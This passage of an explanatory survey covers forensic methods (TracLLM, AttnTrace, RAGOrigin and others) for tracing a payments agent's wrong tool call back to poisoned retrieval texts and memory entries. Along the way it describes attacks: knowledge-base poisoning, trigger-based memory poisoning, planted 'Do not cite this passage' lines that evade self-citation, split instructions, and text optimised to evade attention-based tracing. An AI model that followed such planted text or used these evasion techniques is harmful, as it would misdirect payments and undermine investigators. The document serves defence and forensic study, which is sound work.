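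The search takes four rounds, with at most 8, 10, 10 and 10 groups. If each round samples 20 orders, the search needs at most 20 × 38 = 760 model calls, compared with 1,000 for sampling Shapley values directly. The saving grows with the length of the context. For 200 passages, the search needs at most 1,160 calls instead of 4,000. Later calls are also shorter because they omit the discarded groups.

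Wang and colleagues then adjust the scores in two ways. The first is to average only the largest fifth of a text's increases instead of all of them. This helps when the context contains copies of the same text, which would otherwise split the score. With five equally effective copies, each one comes first in about a fifth of the orders. It adds 0.9 in those orders and nothing in the rest, so its adjusted score is close to 0.9 instead of 0.18.

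TracLLM's second adjustment is to run the search three times, once each with single-text scores, leave-one-out scores (doubled because they tend to be small) and Shapley values. Each text keeps its highest score, so it stays on the list if even one method detects it. The two extra searches add about 80 calls for 50 passages.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the search finds every responsible text if three conditions hold. Either each responsible text must be enough by itself to produce the output, or all of them must be needed together. *K* must be at least the number of responsible texts, and the Shapley values must be exact. The proof doesn't cover mixed cases, such as an instruction that works only together with either of two interchangeable notices. It also doesn't cover Shapley values estimated from sampled orders, which TracLLM uses in practice.

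### AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with TracLLM, uses the model's attention weights instead. A language model processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. For every token, each head computes a weight for how much to draw on each earlier token, and these weights add up to 1. AttnTrace runs the recorded context and output through a model. For each context token, it then averages the weights from all output tokens across all heads and layers.

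Averaging these attention values over each passage works only moderately well. Attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, so the remaining tokens mostly add noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest values in each passage.

Copies also have to share the attention, since the weights add up to 1. For a single head, suppose *m* tokens from the planted texts have similar raw scores, which the model converts into weights. The highest weight among them then has this limit:

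α ≤ 1 / ( 1 + (*m* − 1) *e*^(−Δ) )

Δ is the difference between their highest and lowest raw scores. If the scores are equal, Δ is 0 and the limit is 1/*m*, so with five such tokens, each can get at most a fifth of the attention.

To reduce this effect, AttnTrace draws a random 40% of the texts, scores only those, and averages the results over 30 draws. If five of 50 passages are planted copies, each draw contains 20 passages, including two of the copies on average. Each planted text then competes with fewer others for the model's attention.

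AttnTrace needs about 30 passes through the model but doesn't require it to generate new answers. It uses the model's attention weights, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide, so an investigator must have the model's weights, get help from its provider or use a substitute model. It also needs a graphics processor with a lot of memory. With an eight-billion-parameter model and a context of 30,000 tokens, it used 39.9 GB, compared with 74.8 GB for averaging attention over the full context.

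### Accuracy and running time

Both teams used the same two main tests. In the first, they inserted five copies of an instruction to give a wrong answer into a long document and cut the document into 100-word passages. The MuSiQue documents average about 11,000 words. In the second, they used the *PoisonedRAG* attack, with five malicious texts per question and 50 retrieved texts. HotpotQA, one of the three collections in this test, holds 5.2 million texts.

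The table gives the AttnTrace paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each method had to name five texts. Precision is the share of these that were malicious, and recall is the share of all malicious texts that the method named. Precision and recall are equal for HotpotQA, so the table shows one value for both. AT2, the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns from examples how much weight to give each attention head.

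| Method | MuSiQue: precision / recall | Seconds | HotpotQA: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Asking the model | 0.22 / 0.17 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Single-text contribution | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.68 / 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| ContextCite, 500 versions | 0.72 / 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
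| Plain average of attention | 0.77 / 0.63 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

Leave-one-out failed, as the two-copies calculation predicts. Even a perfect method could not have reached a recall of 1 on MuSiQue, because an inserted instruction can span two passages, which can bring the number of malicious passages above five.

Single-text scoring matched TracLLM on MuSiQue in about a hundredth of the time because each inserted instruction was enough by itself to produce the output. In another experiment, with GPT-4o-mini, the TracLLM team planted two texts that worked only together. Single-text scoring found 14% of the malicious texts in the injection test and 36% in the poisoning test, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. When the AttnTrace team used the same design, their method found 98% and 99%.

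AttnTrace's lead in accuracy depends partly on the model. With Qwen-2-7B, AttnTrace was about as accurate as TracLLM on MuSiQue but still more accurate on HotpotQA (0.99 against 0.89). Its speed advantage was similar for both models.

An attacker may plant more texts than a tracing method returns. TracLLM proposes removing the five texts the method returns, running the model again, and repeating the search if the output is still the same. With ten inserted instructions, this took 2.11 searches on average and had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80. The removals reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

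The payments company would care most about a test in which the wrong answers closely resemble the right ones, since two account numbers may differ by a single digit. The TracLLM paper includes a test that changed one word of the correct answer, for example turning "ATS-6" into "ATS-5". Every text that TracLLM identified was malicious, but it found only 69% of the malicious texts. The test covered only ten cases.

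Nearly all of these results come from small models released in 2024. The newest model whose outputs AttnTrace traced was GPT-5, from 2025. Newer models may respond differently to planted texts. They also often write long reasoning before they act, which these tests of short answers hardly cover.

### Three malicious memories among 50

In another test, the AttnTrace team used an attack called AgentPoison to plant three false records of past tasks in the memory of EHRAgent, a healthcare agent. When a user's request contains a trigger phrase chosen by the attacker, the agent retrieves these records and carries out the attacker's action. The team had the agent retrieve 50 records.

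AttnTrace identified all three malicious records in every case, and removing the five records it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 3%. Its precision was 0.60, the highest possible when a method must flag five records and only three are malicious. With four other trigger designs, recall was between 0.94 and 1, and at most 7% of attacks still worked after the removal. TracLLM did about equally well in its own test of the same attacks.

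This experiment is the closest to the second wrong payment, in which the agent relied on its own note. But the attackers had optimised their trigger phrases by computer, and this unusual text may attract more attention than a plain sentence about a supplier's account. The experiment also traces an action only to a memory in the context, so finding the page that memory came from requires going back through earlier steps of the run.

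These methods always return a fixed number of texts, so some of the texts may be harmless. Software that detects planted instructions can help separate these from the harmful ones. When Wang and colleagues ran one such detector, DataSentinel, on whole long documents, it wrongly flagged every clean one. When they gave it only AttnTrace's top three passages, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed between 0% and 21% of the attacks, depending on the type. It would still miss a false account number, as would any filter that looks for commands.

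### Attacks designed to avoid attribution

An attacker who knows about AttnTrace could try to write a text that controls the output but attracts little attention. The AttnTrace paper tests this with an optimisation program that adds 20 tokens to a malicious text to try to achieve both effects. The test also makes the attacker's task easier by measuring attention in only one layer.

Across 50 questions with ten clean documents each, the attack produced the wrong answer 94% of the time when the extra tokens came first and 98% when they came last. AttnTrace identified the malicious text in every successful attack. The program could not lower the attention on the malicious text to the level of ordinary texts while keeping the attack effective. This is good evidence that AttnTrace works against this search method, but a more capable attacker might find texts that AttnTrace would miss.

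Splitting an instruction into pieces worked better for the attacker. In one design, two texts each contained half of a command, and two others told the model to join the halves and follow the result. AttnTrace found between 77% and 87% of the pieces when it returned five texts, and between 88% and 98% when it returned ten, but more than half of those ten were harmless. The test omitted the user's own instruction because current models mostly resisted the attack when it was included.

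*InceptionRAG* (2026) presents an attack that spreads its influence over several harmless-looking passages, which evens out the model's attention. With only two malicious documents among ten, the attack often produced the attacker's answer, and it got past several filters meant to remove suspicious passages. This doesn't show that AttnTrace would fail, because AttnTrace starts from a known bad output, while a filter has to act before any harm occurs. But AttnTrace's signal should be weakest when attention is spread evenly.

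### When the model already knows the answer

A text can support an answer and still get a low score because the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods for this problem, including ContextCite and TracLLM but not AttnTrace. They further trained three models on cybersecurity texts and compared how each method ranked the same passages before and after that training.

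The agreement score for the rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 would mean that training had made no difference to them. Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages contained material from the extra training. The best method was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The thief's account number is unlikely to be in any model's training data, so this problem should hardly affect the payments case. It matters more if a planted text repeats a false claim that is already common on the web. A low score would then mean that the model would probably have given the same answer without the text, not that the text was harmless. The TracLLM paper suggests checking for this by computing the output's probability with no texts in the context. If that probability is high, the model's own knowledge may explain the output.

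Trinh and colleagues also independently compared methods on newer models, up to Qwen3-32B, and the best method depended on the measure. ContextCite was usually best at predicting how removing random groups of texts would change the output's probability. TracLLM was usually best at picking out the passages a model needed to answer correctly, which is closer to what an investigator needs when looking for the few texts responsible for an output.

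### Faster leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out needs a model call for every text, which is slow when the context contains thousands of texts. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves time by scoring larger sections before smaller ones and by using a smaller model in place of the original. Its scores resemble the original model's less as the replacement gets smaller.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method in which the number of model calls doesn't depend on how many texts are in the context. The method gives each text a masking level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked), varies the levels in random combinations, and computes how sensitive the output is to all of them at once. From this it estimates every leave-one-out score. For an error of about ε, the number of calls is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε. Liaw and colleagues also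 prove that no method using the same kind of calls can do substantially better.

The guarantee depends on the output changing smoothly as the dials turn. So far, the method has been tested on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with 12 short news items, one of which contained the answer to a question. The paper calls this experiment a proof of concept and concedes that computing all 12 scores directly might have been faster.

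The method also needs the model's weights. It takes less compute than calculating leave-one-out scores directly, but because it estimates those scores, it would still give each of two identical planted pages a score near zero.

### Why asking the model is not equivalent

The easiest method is to ask the model which texts its answer came from, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of citation from attribution. A citation normally names a text that supports a statement, while attribution identifies the text that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a contract and states the wrong price, the misread clause caused the error even though no text supports that price.

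A citation is also output from the same model, so a planted text can influence it. The TracLLM team asked GPT-4o to name the five most important texts behind each wrong answer. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o found 88% of the malicious texts, while TracLLM found 80%. When the team added "Do not cite this passage." to each malicious text, GPT-4o's figure fell to 55% on HotpotQA and from 78% to 37% on another collection, MS-MARCO. The malicious email in the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw could include a similar instruction to avoid being cited.

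Removing a text from the context and measuring how the output changes doesn't rely on the model's account of which texts it used. Even if a planted page tells the model not to cite it, this test can show whether the wrong payment depended on that page.

### When only an API is available

Many companies use a model through an API that returns the answer but often not the probability of a given output, and normally not the attention weights. For these cases, TracLLM can compare the texts of answers instead. The model writes a new answer from each selection of passages, and a standard score called BLEU measures how many word sequences it shares with the original. With GPT-4o-mini and three inserted instructions, TracLLM found 90% of the malicious passages.

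For a tool call, investigators can use a simpler measure, which is 1 if the model again proposes paying account 4471 and 0 if it doesn't. If the model's answers vary from run to run, investigators have to repeat each test several times and use the share of runs in which it proposes the payment. Testing several hundred selections can then take thousands of API calls.

The alternative is to trace the output with a substitute model. AttnTrace used the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs from six closed models, including GPT-5. With three malicious texts per question, this found 87% to 92% of the malicious texts on the MuSiQue dataset and 93% to 100% on the NQ dataset. For GPT-5, the figures were 92% and 97%, respectively.

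AttnTrace was also tested on a real 18,350-word research paper whose text contained a hidden order to write a positive review. GPT-4o-mini complied and recommended the paper. AttnTrace, running on Llama, ranked the passage containing the order first in 36 seconds.

A substitute shows which texts Llama would attend to given that output, but it doesn't show what happened inside GPT-5. The two models probably agree when a planted text would stand out to any model, such as a direct order to ignore all other instructions. They may differ if an attack exploits a peculiarity of one model, or if GPT-5 relied on a subtle connection between two passages that a much smaller model would miss. The payments company could use the substitute to narrow 50 passages to five, then rerun the model that made the payment with those five removed one at a time and in combination.

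## Which entries in the whole knowledge base were poisoned?

Removing the altered supplier page may stop one wrong payment but leave later payments at risk. Suppose the attacker had planted eight pages with the false account number instead of altering one. Six of them rank among the 50 passages the agent retrieves, and the other two rank 53rd and 61st. If the company deletes the six, the page that ranked 53rd moves up to 47th, and the agent will read it the next time somebody asks it to pay the packaging firm.

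Contribution scores can't reveal that page in advance, because they cover only the texts in the context. An investigator has to search the rest of the knowledge base, which may hold millions of texts unrelated to the payment.

### The attack these methods were built for

Most research on finding poisoned entries starts from PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues. The paper assumes an attacker who can add texts to a knowledge base, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages, but can't read the knowledge base or use the model. Each planted text must be similar enough to the expected question for the system to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Tracing methods therefore look for texts that meet both conditions.

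Zou and colleagues planted their five texts for each of 100 questions, using HotpotQA, NQ (2.7 million texts) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). They had no access to the retrieval software, but they got the answer they had chosen in 88% to 99% of cases, depending on the collection and on which of eight models, all now old, wrote the answer.

The attacked systems retrieved only five texts per question, and on average 89% to 100% of these were planted. An agent that retrieves 50 passages about a supplier would normally retrieve genuine documents too, which weakens the attack. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer.

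*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far adding texts with the correct answer weakens an attack. On the NQ dataset, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 62% of cases with no added texts, 11% with some and 3% with many more. A version of CorruptRAG, an attack that optimises each planted text individually, succeeded more often, in 88%, 50% and 20% of cases under the same three conditions. Years of invoices with the right account number would give the payments company some protection, but not enough to rely on.

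### Why testing every text would fail

The obvious approach is to test every text in the knowledge base for signs of poisoning. The test's false positive rate is the share of innocent texts it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of planted texts it misses.

Take a test that finds every planted text and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent ones. MS-MARCO contains 8,841,823 innocent texts. If an attacker adds five, the test flags those five and

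0.01 × 8,841,823 ≈ 88,418

innocent texts. Only one flagged text in about 17,700 is then a planted one. The table shows what happens if the investigator first narrows the search to the texts most similar to the question, assuming that all five planted texts are among them.

| Texts tested | Planted | Innocent texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 5 | 88,418 | 0.006% |
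| 200 most similar | 5 | About 2 | 72% |
| 20 most similar | 5 | 0.15 on average | 97% |

The test is equally accurate in all three rows, and only the number of innocent texts changes. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 1.8 million innocent texts for at least half of the flagged texts in the whole collection to be planted.

The first row probably overstates the false alarms somewhat, because a test would flag an article on sheep farming less often than another page about the supplier. But even if the rate were a thousand times lower, the 88 false alarms would still far outnumber the five planted texts. Testing everything would also be slow. At one second per text, a language model would need 102 days to test MS-MARCO one text at a time.

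### RAGForensics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, narrow the search by reusing the system's own retrieval. A planted text must rank highly for the question to have any effect, so their method, RAGForensics, starts at the top of the ranking and works down:

1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer.
2. The program retrieves the top *K* texts for that question, where *K* is the number the system normally retrieves.
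3. A language model reads each text separately and judges whether it tries to induce the reported answer.
4. The program removes the texts that the model flagged and retrieves the top *K* again.
5. It stops when the model has judged *K* texts to be innocent.

The prompt in the third step tells the model to ignore its own knowledge and not to consider whether the reported answer is true. It also asks for a short explanation before the verdict. Without such instructions, a model might refuse to assess a false or harmful text, or judge the text's accuracy instead of its effect.

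With the eight planted pages and *K* = 50, a perfect judge would flag six pages in the first round. The second round would retrieve the passages ranked 51st to 56th, including the planted page at 53. The third would add the 57th, and the search would end because that is the fiftieth innocent passage. The planted page at 61 would remain in the knowledge base. It could no longer reach the context for this exact request, but it might for a differently worded one, or for this one if somebody later deleted a few old invoices.

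Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO against two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions. They used 50 wrong answers for each attack and collection, with five planted texts per question and *K* = 5. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the texts. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly, with false positive rates of 0.4% to 2.7% and false negative rates of up to 3.2%. The results were about as good with 40 planted texts per question.

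Removing the flagged texts stopped the attacks entirely on NQ and MS-MARCO and left them succeeding in 6% to 12% of cases on HotpotQA, but the system still answered correctly in only 40% to 84% of cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore insert a specially marked text with the correct answer and tell the model to give priority to marked texts, which raised accuracy to at least 96%. For the payments company, this would mean phoning the packaging firm and storing the confirmed account number as a marked entry. The marker would have to stay secret, because an attacker who learned it could put it on a false page.

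The judge also can't determine who planted a text or why. If a bookkeeper had copied the false number from the supplier page into a meeting note, RAGForensics would rightly flag the note because it could cause another wrong payment, but the bookkeeper would not be the attacker.

### RAGOrigin

Many of the same researchers found a more serious weakness in RAGForensics. When they tested it against attacks that make a system refuse to answer, it missed more than half of the planted texts. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that instructions in those texts misled the judging model as well. The researchers' newer method, RAGOrigin, relies mainly on measurements instead of a model's verdict on each text.

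It first decides how far down the ranking to look. The program sorts the knowledge base by similarity to the question and divides it into blocks of *K* texts. It gives the model one block at a time, along with the question, and another model checks whether the answer matches the reported one. The search ends when exactly half of the blocks tested so far have reproduced the wrong answer. (One sentence in the paper says to continue until at least half have done so, but that would usually end the search after the first block.)

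In the payments example, the first block of 50 passages leads to the false account. Suppose the second block, which contains the pages ranked 53rd and 61st, does too, but the third and fourth don't. Two of the four blocks have then reproduced the payment, so the search stops at 200 passages. If the second block had led to the correct account, the search would have stopped at 100. Either way, the search area includes all eight planted pages, while RAGForensics's does not.

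RAGOrigin then takes three measurements of each text *u* in this area:

- ES(*u*), the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question;
- SC(*u*), how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text;
- GC(*u*), how well the same small model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

SC and GC are average log probabilities per token. GC is close to the single-text contribution score, except that a small substitute model computes it. Because the measurements have different scales, the program converts each to a z-score by subtracting the average for the search area and dividing by the standard deviation. The responsibility score is the mean of the three:

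RS(*u*) = [ *z*(ES(*u*)) + *z*(SC(*u*)) + *z*(GC(*u*)) ] / 3

RAGOrigin separates planted texts from innocent ones using K-means, which divides the scores into two groups so that each score is as close as possible to its own group's average. This requires no fixed cutoff score, and nobody has to know beforehand how many texts the attacker planted. If six texts scored 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, −0.9, −1.1 and −1.3, the boundary would fall between 0.9 and −0.9, and RAGOrigin would flag the first three.

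However, K-means will also split a set of texts when none of them are poisoned. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any retrieved texts. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model. This check identified 97% of errors that occurred without an attack. It would not help if the false number came from a supplier page that was outdated but not poisoned, because the model couldn't have learned that number in training.

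### Accuracy and cost on the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on the same attacks, using 100 wrong answers for each attack. The attacker planted five texts per question, and GPT-4o-mini answered using five retrieved texts. The table gives false positive and false negative rates, rounded to whole percentages.

| Collection | Attacker's goal | RAGForensics: false positives / false negatives | RAGOrigin: false positives / false negatives |
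|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | A chosen answer (5 attacks) | 4–5% / 0–1% | 0–3% / 0% |
| NQ | A refusal (4 attacks) | 0–2% / 61–80% | 0–1% / 0% |
| HotpotQA | A chosen answer (5 attacks) | 2–6% / 0–1% | 1–2% / 0% |
| HotpotQA | A refusal (4 attacks) | 0–4% / 54–87% | 0–3% / 0% |

RAGForensics would do nearly as well as RAGOrigin against a planted account number, but much worse against a refusal attack meant to make the agent stop paying a supplier. Across five collections, refusal attacks still worked in 55% to 97% of cases after Zhang and colleagues removed the texts RAGForensics had flagged. After they removed the texts RAGOrigin had flagged, neither kind of attack succeeded in more than 1% of cases.

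For each wrong answer, RAGOrigin took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds on a machine with eight A800 graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. RAGForensics took a similar amount of time and had similar fees. In a combined collection of 16.7 million texts, RAGOrigin's false positive rate was at most 2% and its false negative rate at most 1%. Its accuracy depends little on the size of the collection because it scores only the narrowed set.

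In another experiment, RAGOrigin examined only the five retrieved texts and missed between 35% and 80% of the planted texts in six of the nine attacks on NQ. Some planted texts may have ranked below fifth, but the clustering probably also contributed. When nearly all five texts are planted, K-means still divides them into two groups, and RAGOrigin treats the lower-scoring group as clean. Searching further down the ranking adds clean texts for comparison, along with any planted texts that retrieval missed.

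Zhang and colleagues also tried ContextCite and AttriBoT. Neither classified more than 76% of the texts correctly on NQ, which the researchers attribute to the methods' reliance on a single measure. RAGOrigin also did worse when it used only one of its three measures, with false positive rates of up to 15%.

That is a concern for the payments company. Attackers in these tests tailored their texts to a particular question, which raises the first two measurements. A genuine supplier page with one altered number would be no more similar to the request than many unaltered pages about the same firm, so only the third measurement would clearly distinguish it. RAGOrigin might still find it, but would probably also flag more unaltered pages by mistake.

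The tests included attackers who knew how RAGOrigin works. Some added innocent text to their planted texts, and others added strings optimised to lower the second and third measurements. At least 97% of classifications on NQ remained correct. Pairs of texts that worked only together reduced accuracy to 96% on one collection and had less effect on the other four.

### Finding the words within a passage

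RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole passages, but often only a few words are false. The altered supplier page may also contain the supplier's correct address, delivery terms and contact person, which the company would lose if it deleted the page. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which looks for the responsible characters within a passage.

It applies counterfactual replay to the logged context, masking a different part each time. The program begins with a shortcut, masking the wrong answer itself in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If that doesn't work, the search gets progressively finer:

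1. Mask up to five passages, one at a time, and choose the one with the greatest effect.
2. Mask up to five sentences in that passage.
3. If necessary, mask up to 12 shorter phrases, mainly from the two best sentences.
4. Repeatedly halve the best phrase or sentence, up to six times, without going below four characters.

If the wrong answer persists, the program repeats the search with the earlier masks in place, for at most three rounds. Before the halving step, a round takes at most 23 reruns, counting the shortcut. On the supplier page, the search might narrow from the page to the sentence about the new account, and then to "4471".

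The program reports both the text that best matches the wrong answer and the smallest text it found whose removal changes that answer. These can differ. For example, masking only the word "new" might make the agent prefer another account, even though the false information is the number.

Cui and Liu tested five attacks and six models on NQ and MS-MARCO. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 when the program marks exactly the planted characters and 0 when it marks none of them. RAGCharacter averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on NQ and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored at most 0.34, as one would expect of methods that mark whole passages. When Cui and Liu added a step that picks out a short quotation, these two methods scored 0.28 to 0.82 on the four open-weight models.

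RAGCharacter's "false positive rate" was up to 13% on NQ and 23% on MS-MARCO. This is the share of marked characters that were not planted, so it can't be compared with the other papers' rates. The scores apply only to the text that matches the wrong answer, which the program can often find with a simple search. Cui and Liu concede that their method may favour attacks in which the planted text states the answer openly. The scores are therefore weak evidence that RAGCharacter would locate an instruction such as "use the details in the latest notice", which contains no account number.

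RAGCharacter examines only the logged context, so it would miss the planted pages at ranks 53 and 61. The company could use RAGOrigin to find suspicious pages throughout the knowledge base and RAGCharacter to decide what to correct on the pages the agent read. After any correction, the company should run the original request again, because an edited page gets a new embedding and may move in the ranking.

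### When the model declines to answer

Cui and Liu could trace an attack only if the model gave a wrong answer that matched a planted text. For OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, this happened in 3% to 10% of cases, because the model declined to answer in 88% to 97%. Two of Google's Gemma models gave a traceable wrong answer in 82% to 95% of cases on NQ and 51% to 69% on MS-MARCO.

A cautious model would have kept the payments company from losing money. But the planted page would still be in the knowledge base, and nobody would have a false account number to trace. If the company later switched to a less cautious model, that model might follow the page.

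An employee could report the refusal as the wrong output and run RAGOrigin on it. But in RAGOrigin's tests, the planted texts were meant to produce one fixed refusal sentence. A model that refuses because two account numbers conflict may do so in its own words, and the correct page contributes to the conflict as much as the false one. RAGOrigin would then have less information to tell the two pages apart.

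### What happens if the report is wrong

These searches can't begin until somebody notices a bad output, and each report leads only to texts that affect one question. If an attacker poisoned the details of 100 suppliers, the company might need 100 complaints to find all the pages this way. Checking the first page's editing history could be quicker, if it shows that the same account changed the others.

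The report has to be honest, but it doesn't have to be exact. RAGOrigin remained at least 98% accurate on NQ when users worded the question differently from what the attacker expected, and also when they paraphrased the wrong answer. But if the thief falsely complained that a payment to the packaging firm's real account was a mistake, RAGOrigin would look for the texts behind that payment and flag the genuine contract and invoices. Deleting them would help the thief. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend that a person check the findings.

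All three methods look for texts that support the reported output, whether it is true or false, so an investigator can use them without knowing the correct answer. For the same reason, they can't show which account is genuine. The company has to confirm the number with the packaging firm before it treats any flagged page as false.

### If the knowledge base has changed

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search the knowledge base as it is during the investigation, which may be weeks after the payment. Zhang and colleagues simulated a delay by adding ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer. RAGOrigin still classified at least 98% of texts correctly, with false positives of at most 3%.

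That experiment only added texts. If the attacker has since restored the old supplier page, the false version is gone, and K-means may flag a clean page instead. RAGCharacter avoids this problem for the passages in the logged context, but finding other planted pages that have since been removed would require a backup or an old version of the index.

The company should therefore run the search on a copy of the knowledge base from the day of the payment, if its index versions allow that, and again on a current copy. The old copy can reveal pages that the attacker has since cleaned up, and the current one can reveal pages added later. The program should exclude flagged texts from each copy's search results without deleting the originals.

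## How is a tool call traced through many steps and stored memory?

Correcting the supplier page on 11 March didn't prevent the wrong payment in April, because the agent had already copied the account number into its memory. By 10 April, neither the agent's context nor the knowledge base contained the altered page. An investigator who scores the texts in April's context will trace the number only to the agent's notes, and has to follow it back through earlier sessions.

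Long runs cause similar problems even without memory. An agent may act dozens of steps after reading a planted text. If it summarised the text in between, a search for the original wording finds nothing. If several agents share a memory, one may read the text and another may act on it, so each agent's harness holds only part of the record.

### From the payment back to the page

Suppose the company's agent runs ten sessions from 10 March to 10 April. In session 1, it pays the wrong account and saves its note. In session 4, it merges that note with another, about delivery days, into a stored summary about the packaging firm. In session 10, an employee asks it to settle the April invoice. The harness retrieves both the corrected supplier page, which gives the account ending in 2208, and the summary, which gives the account ending in 4471, and the agent pays the account in the summary.

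The investigator works backwards:

1. The payment's arguments in session 10 include the account ending in 4471.
2. The summary is the only text in that session's context that contains this number.
3. The memory's write record shows that the agent made the summary in session 4 from two notes, only one of which contains the number.
4. The agent wrote that note in session 1, and its source field names supplier page 118, revision 7.
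5. The page's editing history shows which user account made revision 7 on 3 March.

If the record for session 4 didn't list the two notes, the investigator could search all ten sessions for "4471", because the number never changed. The search would fail if the planted page had told the agent to prefer the newest bank details and the agent had written that instruction down in its own words.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes two ways planted content survives. It persists while the original memory entry remains, and it propagates when the agent writes it into a new entry or an old, harmless one. By session 4, the account number has both persisted and propagated. Deleting the first note after that would not prevent the April payment, because the summary also contains the number.

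The five links show how the wrong number reached April's context, but the correct number was there too. To learn why the agent followed the summary instead of the supplier page, the investigator has to test that step separately.

### Recording what each step used

A provenance graph stores such links for a whole run. Its nodes are the texts an agent reads, the notes it writes and the tools it calls, and an arrow leads from each input to whatever the agent produced from it.

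If the graph links every text in the context to every output, it soon includes nearly everything. Suppose each session reads 50 passages and five notes, and a different earlier session wrote each note. Tracing the payment back one session reaches 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 passages, and tracing it back two reaches 300 + 25 × 50 = 1,550. Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins call this problem dependency explosion. According to *Minos* (2026), they reduce it by weighting the links or compressing the graph.

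*Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces each argument of a tool call separately, drawing one arrow to the account number from the tool result that supplied it and another arrow to the amount. The program can then count how many untrusted retrievals in a row fed into a value, which is the value's depth. If the employee's request supplied the search term that found the altered page, the account number has a depth of 1. If the agent took the search term from an outsider's email, the depth is 2. When the program can't identify a value's source, it treats the value as hostile.

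Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) extend the graph across sessions in *Ghost in the Agent*. Their program, NeuroTaint, labels anything that comes from a risky source, such as a web page or an email. When the agent saves labeled content to memory as a note, NeuroTaint stores the label in the note's metadata and restores it when a later session retrieves the note. In one test, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and repeats it in a report on day 4. The day 4 log alone would contain only an ordinary note and an ordinary report.

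Whenever the agent calls a sensitive tool, NeuroTaint checks whether labelled content appears in the arguments. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the text beforehand, for shared sequences of characters, and for sentences with a similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source. This last check is for text that influences the agent's actions without any of its words appearing in the arguments. For example, a search result may contain an instruction to send the agent's findings to an outside server before running any code.

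In 400 test scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 94% of the flows from a risky source to a sensitive tool, and 92% of its reports were correct. It took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. Cai and colleagues designed the test set around the kinds of flow their program looks for, so it may do worse on logs from real companies.

An investigator can use only some of these checks after the fact. The marker helps only if NeuroTaint added it before the agent read the text. Similarity of meaning is a poor way to trace account numbers, because two sentences that differ only in four digits mean almost the same thing. The question about the placeholder produces a language model's prediction and a confidence figure that the model made up, so rerunning the step gives better evidence.

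A harness can record the graph's arrows as the agent works, but some systems have a language model reconstruct them from the log. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) warns that planted text in the log can mislead that model too. The system it proposes still runs this risk, and looks for manipulation by comparing the reconstructed graph with a second one.

### Scoring the steps of a run

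A graph narrows the search to the texts that could have contributed. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to measure which of those texts did contribute. They use the term "agentic attribution" for finding what drove an agent's action, whether or not it was a mistake.

Their method shows the run to the model one component at a time (a message, a tool result or a retrieved memory, for instance). After each component *C*ᵢ, it computes how likely the model is to take the recorded action *a*, and the component's score is the increase:

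*g*ᵢ = log *p*(*a* | *C*₁ … *C*ᵢ) − log *p*(*a* | *C*₁ … *C*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that in session 10 the probability that the agent pays account 4471 is 0.001 after the employee's request, 0.6 after the summary and 0.5 after the corrected supplier page. The summary's score is log(0.6 / 0.001) ≈ 6.4 and the page's is log(0.5 / 0.6) ≈ −0.2, so the summary is the component to examine.

Within a high-scoring component, the method then scores each sentence *s*. It adds two quantities, the drop in log probability when the sentence is missing and the log probability with the sentence alone, relative to the full context. The full-context term cancels, which leaves:

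score(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | *s* alone) − log *p*(*a* | everything except *s*)

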